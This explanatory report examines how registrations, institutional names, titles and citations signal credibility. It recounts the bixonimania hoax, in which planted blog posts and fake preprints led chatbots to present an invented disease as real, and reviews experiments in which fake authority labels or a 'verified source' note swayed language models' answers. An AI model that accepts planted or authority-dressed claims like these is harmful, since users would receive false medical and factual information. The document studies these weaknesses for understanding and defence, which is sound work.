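The FDA does not issue certificates of registration. According to *FDA Releases Definitive Statement on Fake Registration Certificates* (2021), a note by the law firm Mintz, this includes certificates for food, drug and cosmetics facilities. Some companies hire a third party to complete the online registration for them, and some of these third parties then produce a certificate, often with the FDA's logo on it.

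The certificates spread in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic increased demand for imported masks, gloves and tests. In March 2021 the FDA wrote to 25 firms, 16 in China and the rest in the United States, asking them to stop issuing the certificates. FDA officials pointed out in a bulletin that month that anyone could already look up a registration online. They could see no purpose for a certificate except to imply that the agency had approved or evaluated something.

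Three months later the agency sent a warning letter to an Illinois company that sold face masks online. The letter, *Fixture Display LLC* (2021), describes two certificates on the company's website, one beside a KN95 mask and the other beside a surgical mask. Both had the FDA's logo and a picture of an eagle with an American flag. Disclaimers on both stated that the certificate did not denote FDA approval and that the FDA did not issue or recognise such certificates. The officials decided that readers could easily overlook this small print and that it did nothing to reduce the misleading impression.

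The KN95 mask appeared to be a model that the FDA had authorised for emergency use by health workers. The surgical mask had no approval, clearance or authorisation, although the website called it "FDA Approved". Both came with nearly identical certificates, so a buyer could not have used the certificates to tell the authorised mask from the unauthorised one.

A language model might handle these disclaimers better than a hurried shopper, because converting a page to plain text removes differences in type size. But the certificates were images on a sales page, so a system that reads only the page's text might get the words "FDA registration" without the disclaimer.

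The FDA has a consumer page warning that the phrases "FDA Registered", "FDA Certified" and "FDA Registration Certificate" "may be used to mislead you", and that they do not mean the same as approved, cleared or authorised. The page also directs readers to separate databases of approved and cleared devices. Anyone checking a device needs one of those, because a search of the registration database could confirm the registration number without showing whether the FDA has approved or cleared the device.

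The same confusion affects supplements like the one in the glucose report. Czopek (2025) explains in *A product says it's 'FDA approved,' 'FDA registered' or 'FDA certified.'* that a food, drug or device facility is "FDA registered" when the agency has its paperwork on file, and that the agency generally does not approve dietary supplements. A supplement seller could truthfully advertise an FDA-registered facility even if nobody had tested the product on a patient.

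### Identity checks on the UK company register

Some registers are becoming stricter. Companies House, which keeps the UK's company register, gained powers in March 2024 to query new information and remove false entries. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024) also sets out new objectives for the registrars, including ensuring that information is accurate and that records do not mislead the public.

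The larger change is that, since 18 November 2025, nobody can form a company until its directors have verified their identities. The people who control it (legally, "persons with significant control") must do the same within 14 days. Existing directors had to verify when their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, which spread the work over twelve months. According to Companies House (2025), people can verify online for free, usually in minutes, with a passport or driving licence or by answering security questions. They can also use an authorised firm, such as an accountant. Each person then receives a code to use for every company role they hold.

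Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that after a year of identity verification, around 90% of live companies had complied and more than 12 million appointments had been verified. The process had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives a more exact compliance figure of 88.1% of companies on 11 November, with another 11.4% on a route towards compliance or enforcement.

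The penalties have been small so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the service's first convictions, in September 2026. A court fined three directors between £80 and £307 each, plus costs. One had verified his own identity but had let a colleague who had not verified hers continue as a director.

The checks make it harder to set up a company under a false or stolen name, and easier to spot disqualified directors and link one person's companies. If the people behind the glucose council abandoned it and set up another, their verified identities would connect the two.

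Identity checks do not test what a company knows or whether its publications are accurate. Someone with a genuine passport can still register a company and publish bad medical advice, and a willing stand-in could verify in place of whoever is really in charge. The checks also had gaps initially because Companies House postponed the rules for limited partnerships and for companies that act as directors of other companies. It plans to add notes to the public register where people have missed the deadline. Until then, a reader should not assume that every registered company has verified directors.

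### What common registers check

The tests for being "registered" vary widely. The table gives general descriptions and approximate costs, excluding advisers' fees. Rules differ between countries and prices change, so the register's own site is the place to confirm details.

| Register or identifier | What it checks | What it does not check | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register (UK) | Required details and directors' identities | Expertise, or the truth of what the company publishes | About £100 or less online |
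| Charity register (England and Wales) | Whether the stated purposes are charitable and benefit the public | Whether the charity's advice is correct | Free |
| Trial registry (ClinicalTrials.gov) | Whether the record is complete and consistent | Whether the record is truthful or the design is sound | Free |
| DOI | Whether the depositor has supplied a description and a link | Peer review or accuracy | Free to authors at some repositories |
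| ISSN, the serial number of a journal or magazine | Whether the publication is a serial | Editorial standards | Usually free |
| ORCID record, a researcher's online profile | Little beyond control of an email address | Most of the jobs and degrees that the holder enters | Free |
| Trademark | Whether the mark is distinctive and, in many countries, whether it conflicts with earlier marks | The quality of the goods or the truth of the claims made for them | A few hundred pounds or dollars |
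| Government supplier list (SAM.gov, United States) | The organisation's legal name and address | Whether the government has bought from it or recommends it | Free |

Charity regulators and trademark examiners reject some applicants, so those registrations show that the holder passed a test. But the test is unrelated to diabetes. A charity can have an admirable purpose and still give poor advice, and a distinctive brand name is not evidence that the pills sold under it are effective.

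An ORCID record can contain both self-asserted entries, which the researcher types in, and issuer-confirmed entries, which a university or publisher adds directly. The existence of the record is almost no evidence of an affiliation, but an entry that the university added is good evidence.

### Weak evidence rather than none

Registers are still useful because they create a public record against which other people can check a registrant's later claims. NIH's *What Study Information Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026) explains that researchers running trials state in advance what they will measure, and readers can later compare that with what they report. If the glucose council had registered an eight-week study of blood sugar and then announced that patients could cut their medication, anyone who opened the record could see the mismatch.

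Regulators use the records too. On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) sent messages about more than 3,000 registered trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared not to have submitted required results or not to have completed the library's review. The agency also publishes some of its formal notices in *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, which lists the responsible parties by name with their trial numbers. A search agent that looks up a trial number could find such a notice, which it could not do for an unregistered study.

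Registration also helped expose the clinics. Turner found his 18 studies because the companies had listed them in a public database. Fung, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research*, examined 1,052 trials of new stem-cell treatments and found that known stem-cell tourism clinics had registered 48 of them. None of the 48 had reported results. Of all the completed trials in the study, 45% had published theirs, although the comparison is rough because some of the clinics' trials may not have finished.

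Some dishonest organisations will avoid leaving such a record, so a registration is weak evidence in the holder's favour, much like the ratio of 1.125 in the glucose example. The record's contents are usually stronger evidence than its existence, and they can count for or against the holder. But a model should be careful about what it infers from a gap in the record, because missing results are common well beyond the stem-cell clinics. The FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them.

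## Official-sounding names and borrowed affiliations

A name is even easier to get than a registration, because an organisation can start using one without filling in any form. The invented International Council for Glucose Safety sounds like a panel of experts appointed by several countries, but one person with a website could have thought of the name in a minute.

### Words that suggest a mandate

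Readers learn what words like "institute", "college" and "council" imply from real institutions. National institutes are often backed by a government, colleges teach or set professional exams, and many councils have a legal duty to the public. An organisation that uses these words suggests that somebody gave it a job to do. *Choose the right name for your business*, a guide for firms in Northern Ireland, lists "British" as implying national importance, "Institute" and "Council" a special status, "Charity" a particular function, and "Royal" a connection with the monarchy. Similar names also cause confusion; in one experiment, many readers misjudged which of two paediatric bodies was the established one.

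UK companies need permission to use some of these words. Companies House's *Choosing a company name* (2019) explains that the controls are meant to stop names from misleading or harming the public. *The Company, Limited Liability Partnership and Business Names (Sensitive Words and Expressions) Regulations* (2014) cover "Accredited", "Association", "Chartered", "Commission", "Council", "Federation" and "Foundation", among many others. For some words, the applicant needs a letter of non-objection from a particular public body. *Annex A* of the government's guidance names the Office for Product Safety and Standards as the body to ask about "Accredited".

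The list omits some words that sound official. According to the law firm CMS, "National", "International", "European" and "United Kingdom" stopped being sensitive words on 31 January 2015. The Northern Irish guide still lists the first three, so it is probably out of date. The regulations do not list "Academy", "Alliance", "College" or "Global" either. If the glucose council were a UK company, it would need permission to use the word "Council", but the name "International College for Glucose Safety" contains no listed words.

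The rules differ elsewhere. New York's company law, for example, requires the consent of state education officials for names that include "college", "university" or "institute".

Each of these rules applies only within its own country, but a web page can come from anywhere. The UK rules also cover trading names, but no official reviews a trading name before it goes on a website. It is also unclear how many official-sounding names the register rejects. Companies House's *Taking a responsible approach to company names* (2025) reports that the agency rejected 560 names in 2024, up from 351 in 2022, but because they might offend people or because registering them could be an offence.

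A model can infer a little from a restricted word in a UK company's registered name, because an official probably had a chance to object to it. It should infer nothing from "International", or from any word in a name it has seen only on the organisation's own page.

### Ways to borrow an affiliation

The crudest way to fake an affiliation is to invent the institution. In 2024 a Swedish researcher posted two fake papers about bixonimania, an eye condition she had made up. Their lead author supposedly worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. A quick search would have shown that neither the university nor the city exists.

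An author who names a real institution that has no connection with the work is harder to catch. The first of the fake papers, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), does this in its reference list. It credits a set of ethical guidelines to an "International Task Force on Bixonimania Research" and links to the website of the Vivekananda International Foundation, a real think tank in New Delhi. It also names the US National Institutes of Health as the publisher of two articles, apparently because the links lead to the agency's online library. A reader who looked up either institution would find that it exists, and would discover the problem only by checking the claimed connection.

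Some affiliations are real but nominal. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering highly cited researchers at foreign universities about $72,000 a year to list it as a second affiliation and hold part-time posts that required only a few weeks on campus. The arrangement lent the researchers' standing to the university, but it could mislead readers about either the university's research strength or the researchers' involvement there. The university would confirm the post, so a model would also need evidence of the work the researcher did there.

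Other people set up a website under a real journal's title and serial number, then charge authors to publish on it. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported that its list of these cloned or "hijacked" journals had passed 300 titles by June 2025. One clone of the education journal *Talent Development and Excellence* got hundreds of its own articles into Scopus, a database many universities use to assess research, where anyone who checked the journal's title would have found it.

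The weak point of a degree claim is usually the accreditation. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that Axact, a software company in Karachi, ran hundreds of websites for fictitious universities and schools and had invented accreditation bodies to vouch for them. Some unaccredited colleges, however, do teach real courses.

Invented experts can gain credibility by being quoted in the press. In 2025 *Press Gazette*, a trade publication for journalists, investigated a supposedly Oxford-educated psychologist whom British newspapers and magazines had quoted many times, and could not establish that she existed. Reporters often request expert comment through online services, and anyone with a chatbot can send back a usable quotation within minutes. Once a newspaper has printed the quotation, a search agent looking for independent evidence of the expert will find the newspaper article.

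### Bixonimania, from blog post to medical journal

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the disease bixonimania and wanted people to be able to trace it, so the case is unusually well documented. She had been teaching students where language models get their data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she invented a university because universities rank highly as sources of information, and a researcher because people count for more than companies.

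| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post about bixonimania appears on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
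| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

Two posts first appeared on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Two preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, followed. News reports often mention only "a preprint server", but the server's own pages show that both appeared on Preprints.org, which the publisher MDPI supports. The first preprint went from "received" to "approved" in ten days and got a DOI. The second, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), went up two days after submission.

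*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* attributes a blog post from the Medium account to an institution, "The Bixonimania Research Foundation", in its reference list. The words "Fictional Reference" follow in brackets, but a shortened citation would leave them out.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted any human reader to notice the hoax. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first preprint includes the statement "this entire paper is made up" and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second describes a trial with "an r-BS design" on "fifty made-up individuals". Both credit the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" and the University of Fellowship of the Ring. The authors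 also misspell their own university as "Austeria" in places.

A model with some knowledge of science could have spotted other clues, even if it knew nothing about Californian universities. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, points out that the ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry. Both preprints give blue light a wavelength range of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The second divides people into Fitzpatrick skin types lettered B to Z, although the real scale has six numbered types.

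A system that read only the abstracts would not have seen many of the clues. Neither abstract contains an admission that the work is invented, or mentions the university or the funders. Both contain the wrong wavelengths, though, and the second also includes the odd skin types. A model asked to summarise the abstracts could have produced a sober account of a rare disease.

The chatbots gave sober accounts of bixonimania. In April 2024, Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light and advised people to see an ophthalmologist. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. The search engine Perplexity reportedly told one user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disease. Perplexity may have taken this figure from the first preprint, which gives a rate of 1 in 90,000, or about 90,000 people in a world of eight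 billion. It may also have come from the first blog post, whose title was a question about how many people suffer from bixonimania.

Later accounts exaggerated the damage. According to the headline of the nurses' article, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but nothing in the article supports this. The newsletter AI Central traces a viral claim of 40 million diagnoses to OpenAI's estimate of how heavily people use ChatGPT for all kinds of health questions.

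The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a teaching hospital in India. Patients with more severe pigmentation reported more screen time, averaging 6.6 hours in severe cases and 3.1 in mild ones. In discussing this result, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. The reference list includes the preprint's full title, with the words "r-BS design".

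This step did the most to make the disease look real. A reader could now find it in a paper by doctors at a real hospital, published in a peer-reviewed journal and available on a website run by the US government's medical library. The doctors may not have meant to deceive anyone. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that mistakes like this happen when authors use AI tools to compile references that they don't read.

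*Cureus* retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), identifies three irrelevant references in the paper, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and states that the editors no longer have confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice does not allege that they invented any patients.

Joke diseases can get into journals without a chatbot's help. Retraction Watch (2025) described a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics believed its images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition with the same name. The journal retracted the report in August 2025, along with five other papers that shared authors with it. Unlike the bixonimania papers, none of the six had been cited.

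Chatbots gave mixed answers about bixonimania by the time *Nature* was preparing its report. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* says that in March 2026 ChatGPT called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but described it as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. After *Nature*'s report came out, some chatbots began giving skeptical answers about the disease, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*.

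By April 2026, a search for "bixonimania" brought up many articles explaining the hoax. Chatbots could give better answers after that just by repeating those articles, so the improvement does not show that they had become better judges of sources. Some systems still give wrong answers after a correction is published. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, retested chatbots on false stories after publishing its corrections. On some fake images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model now gave the right answer, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. The people behind the glucose report would have an easier time fooling chatbots, since nobody has published an article debunking their council.

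### Did the fake university matter?

The experiment shows that chatbots can repeat claims about a disease that doesn't exist. It is much weaker evidence that a false affiliation influenced their answers, and they may not have used the affiliation at all.

The dates are the best reason for doubt. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. The first preprint reached the server two days later and went online on 26 April. If the date is right, Copilot described the disease before either paper from Asteria Horizon University was available, and the blog posts are the most likely source.

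Osmanovic Thunström's explanation centres on training data, particularly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But four weeks is very little time for a blog post to be archived, used in training and reflected in a released product. Copilot could search the web through Bing, so it more likely found the post that way. Training may matter more for answers given months later.

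Until the *Cureus* paper appeared, a search for "bixonimania" would probably have found almost nothing but the planted posts and papers, which all presented the disease as real. Even a system that ignored affiliations completely would have had nothing to contradict them. Some of the people testing the chatbots also asked about bixonimania by name, which can lead a model to assume that it exists.

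The chatbots did somewhat better on questions about symptoms, which are a fairer test. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

The models that relied on the preprints either ignored the university affiliation or gave credit for the word "University" without checking it. A model that weighed the affiliation properly would have trusted the papers less, because a quick search would have found no such university. The answers can't show which mistake the models made, because none of the four planted items was a copy of a preprint without the university's name. Only a controlled test that presents the same text under different institutional names could show that.

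The affiliation may have mattered more to people. A screener at Preprints.org might have looked harder at a paper from an author with no institution, and the Indian doctors might have hesitated to cite one. Osmanovic Thunström believes their citation then made language models treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, but she gives no figures from before and after the citing paper appeared.

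### Unfamiliar names and honest bodies

Many honest institutions have names that most readers have never heard, so a strange name is not a good reason for distrust. Osmanovic Thunström also works for Chalmers Industriteknik, a real Swedish research organisation that may be as unfamiliar to a reader in Texas as Asteria Horizon University. The hospital in the *Cureus* case, the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research, is also real.

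People's instincts are a poor guide to whether a name or affiliation is genuine. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes an event at the Cambridge Festival where four speakers presented their work and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers received the most votes. One was an astrophysicist in galactic archaeology, which studies the Milky Way's history through the chemistry of old stars. An audience member thought the field had "too cool a name to exist". The two deceivers were an actor posing as a climate researcher and a real researcher who had falsified her results. The event was a game with four short talks, so it can't show how often people make such mistakes.

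An unfamiliar name, like a failed check on an affiliation, should count heavily against a publisher only if a model would normally recognise genuine bodies of the same kind. Small patient groups are hard to recognise because there are many of them, they come and go, and some have little more than a social media page. Universities in California are much easier because there are only a few hundred, and public lists cover nearly all of them. If a model cannot find Asteria Horizon University on any list, that is good evidence that somebody made it up, but failing to find a diabetes support group that started last year is much weaker evidence.

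## How models weigh titles, institutions and citations in a prompt

Several research teams have run the kind of controlled test that the bixonimania experiment lacked. In most of these tests, the researchers change only the name or title attached to a piece of information and measure how much a model's answers change.

Names and titles, even ones the researchers had made up, often changed the models' answers substantially. In the largest test, journal prestige hardly changed them, which needs explaining. In all of these experiments, the researchers put the text directly into the prompt, so the models could not look anything up as a search agent could.

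### Invented agencies against invented people

For *Whose Facts Win?*, three researchers in Heidelberg tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on facts about fictional entities, so that no model could already know the answers. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. Each prompt showed a model two tables that disagreed on one detail and asked which value was right, with A and B as the only possible answers. One table might come from the "Civil Registry" of a town that doesn't exist, and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505.

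A model may favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its source, for example because it comes first. The researchers therefore asked each question with and without the source labels and took the difference:

source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A with no sources named

Both probabilities are shares of the total probability that the model gives to A and B. Suppose a model gives A 50% without labels, and 70% when A's table is labelled as coming from a registry and B's as coming from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged this figure over all the pairs.

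All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked first overall, newspapers second and the two kinds of individual last.

An official-sounding name was enough to produce this effect. The towns were fictional, so no model could have learned that their registries kept good records. Whoever invented the glucose council would be relying on the same effect.

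The result doesn't show that the models were wrong to respond this way. The researchers chose agencies to suit each subject, and a real civil registry would be a better source for a date of birth than a stranger on social media, so favouring the registry is sensible when a model has no other evidence. It becomes a mistake when anyone could have typed the registry's name, but the experiment had no condition in which a model could have noticed that.

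The models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but an academic title before a person's name made little difference.

Most of the models also gave a low probability to "Can't be answered" when the researchers added it as a third answer. With the sources named, nine of the 13 models averaged below 13%, and the other four averaged between 40% and 56%. Naming the sources changed these figures only slightly for most models.

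These numbers come from the probabilities of single answer tokens, so the models could not reason about the sources or write a qualified reply. All the prompts were in English, and the conflicting values were equally plausible. The label might influence a model less when one of the values is absurd.

### The same table twice

Repetition easily overturned the models' ranking of sources. When researchers set a government agency's table against a social media user's table and showed the user's table twice, every model favoured the user, and the average preference moved by about 30 points.

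They also tested whether agreement between people had the same effect. When two users each had their own copy of the table, the preference moved by about 34 points. When a single table named both users as its source, it moved by only about 6 points, and the models still favored the government. Two users agreed in both cases, so the models were mostly responding to repeated text.

This is a crude form of the error described earlier, in which a search agent counts one signal several times. Someone promoting the glucose report could exploit this error by posting the same paragraph on a second website, without finding anyone else who agreed with it.

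### Physicians, students and "verified" sources

A person's title can make a model's answers better or worse. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line stating that a person with a particular title thought the answer was, say, B. The medical titles ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician.

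A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed the clearest pattern on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It answered 54.3% correctly without any endorsement. The table shows how its accuracy changed with the endorser's title.

| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
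| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised the model's accuracy by 38.1 points, while a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by 35.6 points. The model was also more confident in its answers after a physician's wrong endorsement than with no endorsement. It did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when nobody endorsed any answer.

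A model that gets 54% on its own should usually defer to a real physician, who would probably do better. But the model's only evidence of the physician's title was a self-asserted claim that anyone could have typed.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible to endorsements as other models. Their method weakens that conclusion, because they took each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting the reasoning models reason first. The method also seems to have misread some models. Phi-4 scored only 27.2% on MedQA without an endorsement, little better than guessing among four options, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by 22 points when a first-year student endorsed a *wrong* answer. The results are easier to trust for models that started from a reasonable score, such as Phi-4-Reasoning. It started at 69.5%, gained 28.6 points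 when a physician endorsed the right answer, and lost 37.9 when a physician endorsed a wrong one.

In a later experiment, *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight newer models trivia questions and let them write out their answers. They added a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ended with a wrong answer. They then counted how often each model switched to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without such a note.

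| Model | Correct answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |

The note named no source to support the word "verified," but the wording still mattered. Among the five open-weight models, the only ones given this further test, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer produced the fewest switches, and the "verified" note produced the most.

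Kumar and Chopra compared the note with a line in which the user claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer. The user's line usually had much less influence. The note raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user's line lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20, the note added 79.6 points and the user's line added 0.8. One plausible reason is that developers train models to stop agreeing with users out of politeness, and this training doesn't carry over to claims about sources. If so, a document author who writes "verified" could influence the answer more than the user does.

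More charitably, a model could have taken the note as an assurance from the user or operator that someone had checked the source, because the note appeared in the prompt. That explanation would be less plausible for the word "verified" on an unknown website.

Gemini's result shows that a model can resist such notes almost completely. But the 0.6% figure covers only the roughly 77% of its replies from which the researchers could extract a usable answer.

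### Familiar names, handles and logos

Models may treat institutions they know differently from invented ones. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets, research journals, conferences and online shops. In the main experiment, they showed a model two news stories with the same meaning, labelled them with different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have chosen each outlet about equally often. The larger models instead had strong preferences, and these tended to be similar across models.

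Some of these preferences were sensible. When the models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, but 19% of the time if it was computer vision. They also favoured the electronics shop Best Buy far more often for electronics than for groceries.

The models were less reliable at recognising the same source under different names. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. The models generally treated similar-looking names alike. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this with deceptive names. A genuine institution could also lose credit if the prompt gave only its handle.

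The researchers then hid the names and gave only credentials. All the models favoured sources with a higher H5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They were inconsistent about follower counts, and some favoured sources with fewer followers. They also responded differently to a source's founding date than to its age in years, although the two give the same information. All 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* had favoured higher follower counts, so the effect of follower counts may depend on whether the prompt asks about a disputed fact or about the quality of journalism.

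Results were similar with real articles. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that groups coverage by political leaning, and had models choose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now had the names they favoured. The smaller models were mostly an exception because their preferences were weak.

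Images can have the same effect. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to vision-language models, which read pictures as well as text. They changed only the masthead and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave "yes" a probability of more than 99% for the *New York Times* and about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of eight outlets closely matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, although it rated the *Daily Mail* much too highly. A logo with no readable name also affected the answer.

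That question is about the source, so the masthead should affect the answer. More worryingly, when Liao and Cao rewrote articles to show signs of poor sourcing, the model still tended to answer "yes" if the masthead was respected. The masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing. This test also asked about the source, so it may exaggerate how much a masthead would affect a judgement of the article itself.

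Across the seven models tested, a web address could outweigh an article's content, much as a masthead could. The journalist's name, appeals to authority in the text and the page layout did not. A letterhead might therefore help the glucose report more than the professor's name would, but probably only if it imitated an organisation the model already knew.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

Medical documents offer a more realistic but less controlled test. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. They used 140 health rumours from online forums, short clinical cases that physicians had checked, and real hospital discharge notes into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation. Several models accepted a false recommendation that patients with bleeding from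 an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, an example described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports a study in which AI models accepted false information about 32% of the time overall, almost 47% when it appeared in discharge notes and 9% when it appeared in Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, who helped lead the study, argued in a statement released by Mount Sinai that these models respond more to how a claim is worded than to its accuracy.

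The gap between 47% and 9% is weak evidence for that claim, because the discharge notes and the Reddit posts contained different falsehoods. The forum rumours included one about rectal garlic, and many web articles debunk ideas like that. A mistaken sentence about milk in an otherwise sound clinical note is much harder to spot. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers would have needed to put the same false claim in both settings.

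Another part of the study did keep the claim fixed. The basic prompt asked the model to find incorrect medical information, and other versions added a fallacious argument to the same case. In one version, the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. According to Omar and colleagues, this appeal to authority made models more likely to accept false claims in the discharge notes and clinical cases, but made no material difference for the forum rumours. A title may therefore increase acceptance most when the falsehood is already plausible. By contrast, saying that the advice was popular cut overall acceptance to about one in eight.

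### Why journal prestige seemed not to matter

The largest of these experiments found almost no effect from prestige. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They attached real citations to some claims and made-up ones to others, producing 220,564 prompts. The made-up citations named journals and other venues from four levels of prestige. Another model then judged whether each response was factually wrong.

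Within each model, error rates across the four levels of prestige differed by no more than 3.7 points, with no steady rise or fall. A made-up article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. This is hard to reconcile with models switching their answers when a claim comes from a physician or a "verified source".

Adding a citation made all seven models less accurate on average across true and false claims. Made-up citations raised the error rate on true claims by between 3.2 points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure "under authority pressure".

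Deference to citations doesn't explain the errors on true claims well, because a model that deferred to a citation supporting a true claim would have been right more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, made-up citations also reduced errors on false claims. Models that reject more claims, both true and false, are behaving as if the citation made them suspicious.

The study's design gave the models good reason to doubt the citations. Half came from a different field, so a medical claim might be paired with a law journal article. The general-knowledge claims were taken from Wikipedia and had no academic sources of their own, so even their "real" citations were borrowed from unrelated papers. Made-up citations did the most damage to true claims in this group, with error rates of about 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78% for Llama. A cautious reply that questioned the citation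 and declined to confirm the claim might also have counted as an error, because the judging model had only two labels and could not look up citations.

Suspicion cannot explain every result, because the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims. The paper also overstates its finding that true claims with made-up citations were the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B got 24% of those wrong, compared with 42% of false claims with no citation.

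The studies probably disagree about prestige partly because their tasks differed. Khurana and colleagues showed one claim with one citation, so the model had no other journal to compare it with. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between papers from different venues, and the venue mattered a great deal. Some of that effect came from how well the journal suited the topic, but the models' consistent response to the H5-index suggests that prestige mattered too.

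The overall error rate could also hide an effect of prestige. Suppose a famous journal raised a model's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for both true and false claims. The model would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones, and in a set with equal numbers of each, its overall error rate would stay the same. The prestige comparison appears to combine true and false claims in this way, so a flat result doesn't rule out deference to famous journals. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check by counting how often the models accepted each kind of claim.

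The wording of the label also affects error rates. Changing the citation format shifted them by 4 to 17 points, far more than prestige did. Putting "According to" and the source before the claim was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, and Kumar and Chopra used the same opening for their note about a verified source. "Board-certified physician" also makes the person's expertise explicit, while a journal's name conveys its standing only if the model has learned how the journal ranks.

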